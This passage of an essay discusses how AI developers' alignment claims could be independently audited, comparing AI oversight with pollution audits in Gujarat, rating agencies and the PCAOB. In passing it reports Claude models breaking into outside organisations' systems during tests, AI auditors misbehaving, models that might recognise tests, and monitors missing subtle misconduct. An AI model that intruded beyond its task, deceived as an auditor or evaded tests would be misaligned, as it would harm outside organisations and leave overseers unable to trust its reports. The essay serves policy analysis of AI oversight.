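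Their proposed comprehension audits, introduced in the section on Illinois, are meant to catch this. Each audit covers one "contribution", such as an experiment, a new dataset or a change to how a model is trained. A contribution may consist of hundreds of edits by AI agents, but the people who directed the work and accepted the results are responsible for all of it and explain it in a meeting that resembles a thesis defence. No single person has to know everything, as long as somebody responsible understands each key part.

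Good familiarity with the main findings and their analysis is enough. If a model had stopped mentioning shortcuts, an auditor could ask the team which parts of the model's output the training had penalised and how they had checked. If nobody knew, the team would have to find out before continuing.

Auditors would examine only a sample, so they would probably catch a widespread problem but miss a rare one. If the staff did not understand 10 per cent of contributions, an auditor who checked 20 at random would have an 88 per cent chance of picking at least one of them. If the figure were 1 per cent, the chance would be 18 per cent. Auditors should therefore examine changes to training and safeguards more often than minor work.

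Bodkin and colleagues have some evidence that the problem is real. They found that leading open-source AI projects were producing more code with fewer human review comments per line, and that the rate was much lower for automated accounts. Fewer comments do not prove less understanding, since reviewers might be using other tools or have less to correct. They also cite randomised experiments in which programmers who learned a new software library with AI's help understood it less well. The proposal is reasonable on that evidence, but the paper includes no trial of the audits, and staff might learn to prepare convincing explanations of work they had barely examined.

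### AI systems as auditors

People also cannot read everything that AI agents produce, so developers use AI systems to check it. Anthropic's August report includes Claude's review of the misalignment argument. Such a review can find errors, but a misaligned model would have a reason to approve the argument, so its approval provides little independent evidence.

AI systems are more useful for searching records, but they can miss things. In 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it thought Claude might have had internet access. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company used an AI agent for speed and found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into outside organisations' systems. The search missed a set of transcripts in which the model had also had internet access. Staff noticed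 these transcripts, which contained a fourth incident, in August while assembling material for METR.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. It first scanned them for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that the scan flagged. The search found the same four incidents and no others that were as serious.

Finding all four incidents again is less reassuring than it seems. A search with a 47 per cent chance of catching any one incident would still catch all four about 5 per cent of the time, so the result shows, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the search catches more than 47 per cent of incidents. Even that assumes the four are typical, but all four came from tests built by the same outside partner.

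A verifying body could better estimate the share of incidents the search catches by secretly adding several hundred invented incidents of different kinds to the records, much as *SoundnessBench* hides known counterexamples to test verification tools. If the search found 299 out of 299, the body could say with 95 per cent confidence that the search catches more than 99 per cent of incidents like those. The body would still have to compare the AI system's verdicts with those of human experts. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* reports that Anthropic recommends this comparison for all AI graders.

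The auditor could still deceive deliberately. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research* reports that Anthropic told investors in October that AI systems assigned to assess other models had misbehaved. The company also disclosed that its monitoring does not cover every deployment and may miss subtle misconduct. Using another developer's model as the auditor would reduce the risk that it shares a fault with the audited model, but the two might have learned similar habits from similar data. A certifying body would therefore need some assurance about the auditing model's own alignment before relying on its verdicts.

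### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a more permanent arrangement in an essay calling for slower progress in AI. Each leading developer would give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The team would check whether the company followed its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of finished models and of the training that produced them. Amodei compared the team to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks, and committed Anthropic to the arrangement whether or not other developers followed. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the wider call for a slowdown.

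According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic has said it is giving six METR staff this kind of access to its premises and researchers. The October review predates the arrangement's terms, and McCandlish described the November assessment as separate from it, so neither shows how well embedding works. Embedding could at least let evaluators ask about a training error on the day the company discovers it, while a reviewer who reads a report months later depends on somebody having written the error down.

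Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR lacks independence, staff and authority. METR has disclosed that some of its people have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges notes that the rules for accountants would treat living with or dating someone at the audited company as a conflict of interest.

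METR does not accept payment from AI companies, although KSL reports that they have given it free use of their models. Job offers can also put pressure on auditors. One co-author of the November assessment received an offer from Anthropic during the project and declined it. METR has since changed its policy so that anyone in that position must withdraw from the work. A staff member told Mother Jones that METR considers it extremely important to minimise pressure from professional, material and social connections. METR deserves credit for its disclosures, but such conflicts will keep arising in a small field where most experts know one another.

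Six people are also very few for a company whose models generate hundreds of millions of transcripts. They would have to choose a small part of the work to examine closely and search the rest with AI systems, which have the weaknesses already described.

The objection about authority is the hardest for METR to answer on its own. A bank cannot dismiss its examiners, because the law gives them the right to inspect it. Gyges argues that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it gives METR. An evaluator in that position may hesitate to start a dispute that could end its access, even if nobody threatens it. Under California's November proposals, by contrast, evaluators would have a legal role and would send regulators their unredacted findings. Anthropic could still keep its research methods from competitors, but it could not withhold them from the regulators who had to decide whether its claims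 were true.

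## An experiment on who pays the auditor, and bodies that oversee auditors

Even an evaluator with a legal right to inspect a company may be lenient if the company chooses and pays it. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from factory pollution, where a second team could check the auditors' reports. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat.

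### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996 Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to commission an environmental audit every year. An auditor visits three times, measures the pollution and reports to the factory and the state regulator. The scheme had sensible safeguards on paper. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years running, and auditors could lose their certification for filing false reports.

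But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost roughly 40,000. Many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

The experiment covered 473 plants in two industrial regions. The researchers randomly selected about half of them for a new system with four parts:

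- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days later.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closest to the colleges' earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

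The other plants continued to choose and pay their auditors. Near the end of the experiment, the colleges repeated the measurements at a sample of these plants too. The auditors had reported that 93 per cent of the plants were within the legal limit for particles in smoke, most of them only just, but the colleges found that 59 per cent were above it. Across all pollutants, about 29 per cent of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

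The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported compliance less often at the plants in the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from attracting more honest firms.

Pollution also fell, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, mainly because the dirtiest plants discharged less into the water. A few extreme readings affect this figure, which drops to 0.11 when the highest 1 per cent of readings are capped. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than three percentage points, which could be chance. The regulator's penalties probably explain this pattern, since honest audits gave a plant little reason to change unless a penalty was likely. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70 per cent of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in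 fewer than 10 per cent of cases just above the limit.

### What the experiment can and cannot separate

Duflo and colleagues introduced random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements together, so they cannot say how much each contributed. They had too few plants to test each change separately, and they expected some of the changes to fail without the others. A flat fee would achieve little if plants could still pick a lenient auditor, and an assigned auditor might take a bribe if nobody repeated the measurements.

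The accuracy bonus started a year later, which gives some evidence of its separate effect. Reported pollution at plants in the new system fell during the first year, then rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants when the bonus began. But something else might have changed at the same time. California could not assume that false reports would fall by 80 per cent if it adopted only the proposal that the state assign evaluators.

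The repeat measurements are the hardest part of the Gujarat experiment to copy for alignment. There, a second team could measure the same smoke with the same equipment. An overseer could similarly check reports on how a system responds to a halt order, by giving new orders and counting how often it stops late. If the overseer checked a random fifth of an auditor's reports, an auditor that falsified ten would have only an 11 per cent chance of having none of them checked.

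For alignment as a whole, a second team would probably use similar tests to the first. If the model recognised the tests, both teams could reach the same wrong conclusion. A bonus for matching the second team would reward that shared mistake and penalise an auditor who had found a hidden problem. Gujarat's auditors knew how to measure smoke but had little reason to report it honestly, whereas even an honest alignment auditor could lack a reliable way to measure alignment.

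A theoretical proposal by the economist David Rahman, which Duflo and colleagues cite, offers a partial substitute. The overseer secretly changes the thing being monitored and checks whether the monitor reports the change. An AI overseer could do this with a blind exercise like the one in the previous section, mixing models trained to have a hidden objective with ordinary ones. An auditor that missed most of the altered models would clearly have failed, but one that found them all might still miss an objective that nobody had planted.

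### Rating agencies and other ways to pay

Credit rating agencies show what can happen when a government approves the checkers but doesn't change who pays them. Before 2008, banks paid officially recognised agencies to rate packages of loans and could go to another agency if a rating was too low. Financial regulations also used ratings, so a bank could benefit from a high rating even if investors doubted it.

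Duflo and colleagues summarise two studies that suggest the problem was not just a lack of skill. In the first, an agency's internal surveillance team judged complex debt packages more accurately than the team that dealt with the business side, and the gap between the two teams' judgments predicted later downgrades. The second compared ratings of the same companies by an issuer-paid agency and an investor-paid agency. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake.

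There are several alternatives to letting a company pay an auditor of its choice, but each leaves some pressure on the auditor.

| Who pays | Example | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The company, before it knows the result | A 2008 agreement between New York's attorney general and rating agencies | The company can choose a more lenient auditor next time |
| Investors or customers | An investor-paid rating agency | People who do not pay may still benefit, so there may be too little money |
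| A central pool, with assigned auditors | Gujarat's experiment | Whoever runs the pool has to resist pressure and recognise good work |
| Donors | METR | The company can still refuse access |

A central pool looks the most promising for AI, provided it is funded by a levy that does not depend on how thorough an audit is. California's advisers proposed a surcharge on the fees developers pay auditors, but CalMatters reports that the money would go to a public computing service. Such a surcharge would make a thorough audit more expensive, whereas a levy based on a developer's revenue would not.

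An AI auditor also needs time to learn how a company works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year where starting with a new client is costly. Their experiment partly answers Scholl's objection that random assignment would end useful competition, because auditors in Gujarat could still earn more by being accurate. But that kind of competition needs a second measurement good enough to judge the auditors by.

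### The board that inspects financial auditors

After the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, most clients of its auditor, Arthur Andersen, left the firm. Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, under which companies still paid their own auditors. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator, had supported making companies change auditors periodically, but Congress instead created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to oversee auditors.

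Any firm that audits a US public company must register with the Board, one of the requirements listed in the official guide *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB)*. The Board inspects firms with more than 100 public-company clients every year and the others at least once every three years. It gets most of its money from a fee on public companies and brokers, so it does not depend on the audit firms for its income.

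Inspectors examine parts of selected audits, and in 2025 they covered 780 audits and 143 firms (Jha, 2026, *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025*). The most widely used result is the deficiency rate, the share of inspected audits in which the auditor had too little evidence to support its opinion. In the table, the figures for the six largest US firms come from Ho and Flook (2026, *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*), and the totals come from Jha and the PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025).

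| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |
| All inspected firms | 46% | 39% | 23% |

Inspectors select most of the audits they review because those audits look risky, so these rates do not estimate the share of all audits that are deficient. The rates could also change if inspectors selected audits differently, even if the auditors' work stayed the same.

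EY attributes its improvement to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. The Board's chair, Demetrios Logothetis, says the Board is still working out what produced the results. George Kramer, a lawyer who worked for the Board for 12 years, is sceptical of them in *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026). The combined rate for the four largest firms fell from 20 to 8 per cent in a year, while the earlier trend pointed to a rate between 14 and 17 per cent. Kramer puts the probability that chance alone caused the fall at one in 14,000, but this does not show whether the auditors improved or the inspections became softer.

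Firms can ask the Board to change draft findings, and can then appeal to the SEC. Kramer suspects that some of the largest firms succeeded, partly because their latest reports were dated up to two months apart, whereas all four had the same date the year before. Kramer concedes that this is speculation, and outsiders cannot check because the law keeps the process confidential.

The Board has come under political pressure. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished it, but the Senate removed the provision. The SEC has since replaced all but one of the Board's members. The SEC (2026) approved a 2026 budget of $362.1 million for the Board, 9.4 per cent less than the year before. Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026) reports that the Board brought 37 disciplinary cases in 2025, down from 51, and that penalties halved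 to about $17.6 million.

In August 2026 the Board planned to close the office that represented investors, according to *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* (Cohn, 2026). The Board is still operating, and in November it reorganised its enforcement staff into five specialist units, according to *What PCAOB Division Reorganization Means For Enforcement* (Ceresney, June and Flinn, 2026).

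### A similar board for AI auditors

Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" for AI that would set minimum standards, accredit auditors, and fine those that seriously broke the rules or refer them to the authorities. It could also withdraw accreditation. Like the existing Board, it would be a private non-profit, so it could offer higher salaries than a government department to compete with AI companies for staff.

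Their most useful suggestion is for the oversight body to have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access as the first. This would show whether different auditors reach the same conclusion from the same evidence, which an inspector cannot learn by reading one auditor's files. Repeating a whole company's audit would be expensive, but an inspector could repeat only the work behind a few important conclusions.

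To keep the body independent of the industry, Brundage and colleagues would give people from outside AI and auditing a significant share of its board seats. They would also draw its funding from several sources and let several governments appoint and remove board members. The accounting board's recent experience supports dividing that power among governments, since a single agency was able to replace nearly all of that board's members. But governments that compete over AI might struggle to agree on appointments, and might not want one another's appointees to see their developers' secrets.

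Creating such a body would require legislation. In the meantime, Brundage and colleagues want AI companies, insurers, investors and philanthropists to fund independent assessments of auditors. Buyers and insurers could use the published results to decide whose reports to accept.

### When every layer checks paperwork

More oversight may only produce more documents. A developer tests its model and records the results, an auditor reads the record, and an overseer reads the auditor's file. All three may follow the rules without anyone outside the developer having tested the model.

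The accounting board's deficiency rate has this weakness because it measures whether auditors gathered enough evidence, not whether their conclusions were right. The Center for Audit Quality, which represents the audit industry, cautions in *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026) that inspection findings are not a comprehensive assessment of a firm.

Logothetis wants inspectors to use audit firms' internal assessments to identify risky audits, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program* (2026). This might let the Board inspect more audits, but it would also make the Board more dependent on documents from the firms it is supposed to check.

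The safeguards that failed in Gujarat were also largely about paperwork, such as certificates and limits on how long an auditor could keep a client. The new system added measurements at the plants.

For AI, repeating tests can remain affordable even with many layers of checkers. Suppose each layer repeats a fifth of the tests done by the layer below, at the same cost per test. Even infinitely many layers would add only 1/5 + 1/25 + 1/125 + …, or a quarter of the cost of the original tests. The harder problem is that every layer may use a test with the same fault.

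### Where the chain of checkers can end

Repeating a measurement can settle a dispute about a fact without appealing to a higher authority. If two teams disagree about how often an agent stops late, a third can rerun the trials. Duflo and colleagues warn that the teams repeating the measurements might eventually collude with the auditors, so an overseer would need to vary which teams it uses.

Public reproducibility goes further because anyone with the necessary skill can check the result. It suits formal proofs, within the limits of their trusted base, and tests of models with published weights. For other models, Brundage and colleagues ask only that another auditor with the same access and the full report be able to repeat the key steps, so the public would still depend on the few people with that access.

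Publishing the tests could also allow a developer to train its model on them. Brundage and colleagues suggest adding distinctive markers to test data, so that an auditor can later detect whether a model was trained on it. An auditor could also record its questions and pass marks before testing begins and publish them afterwards, which would show whether the auditor had changed the standard after seeing the results.

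Legal liability gives auditors a reason to be careful even if nobody routinely checks them. But courts usually act only after someone has been harmed and can connect the harm to the auditor's mistake. Scholl notes that an accounting firm for the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX was fined just $745,000, and that governments avoid destroying large accounting firms because so few remain. For a small AI auditor with $10 million in assets, the threat of a $100 billion claim is little more of a deterrent than the threat of a $10 million one, since either would bankrupt it.

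Heavy liability could also make auditors refuse the riskiest systems, where their work would be most valuable. Brundage and colleagues therefore want to protect auditors who act in good faith and follow established practices. They add that the law should still let victims hold the developer or the auditor responsible.

Choosing an acceptable level of risk is a value judgement, so a public authority that answers to voters needs to make it. In the United States, the accounting board answers to the SEC, whose members the president nominates and the Senate confirms. Congress can investigate both bodies. Kramer argues that Congress could probably obtain the confidential inspection findings.

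An election does not make an authority's factual judgements correct, and a government may deliberately weaken a check that its predecessor created. Voters can object to these failures only if they know about them, so the authority has to publish enough evidence for outsiders to detect them. For a halt order, independent teams could repeat the trials and expose a wrong verdict. For alignment as a whole, the authority would have the final say, but nobody could yet reliably detect its mistakes by measuring the system again.
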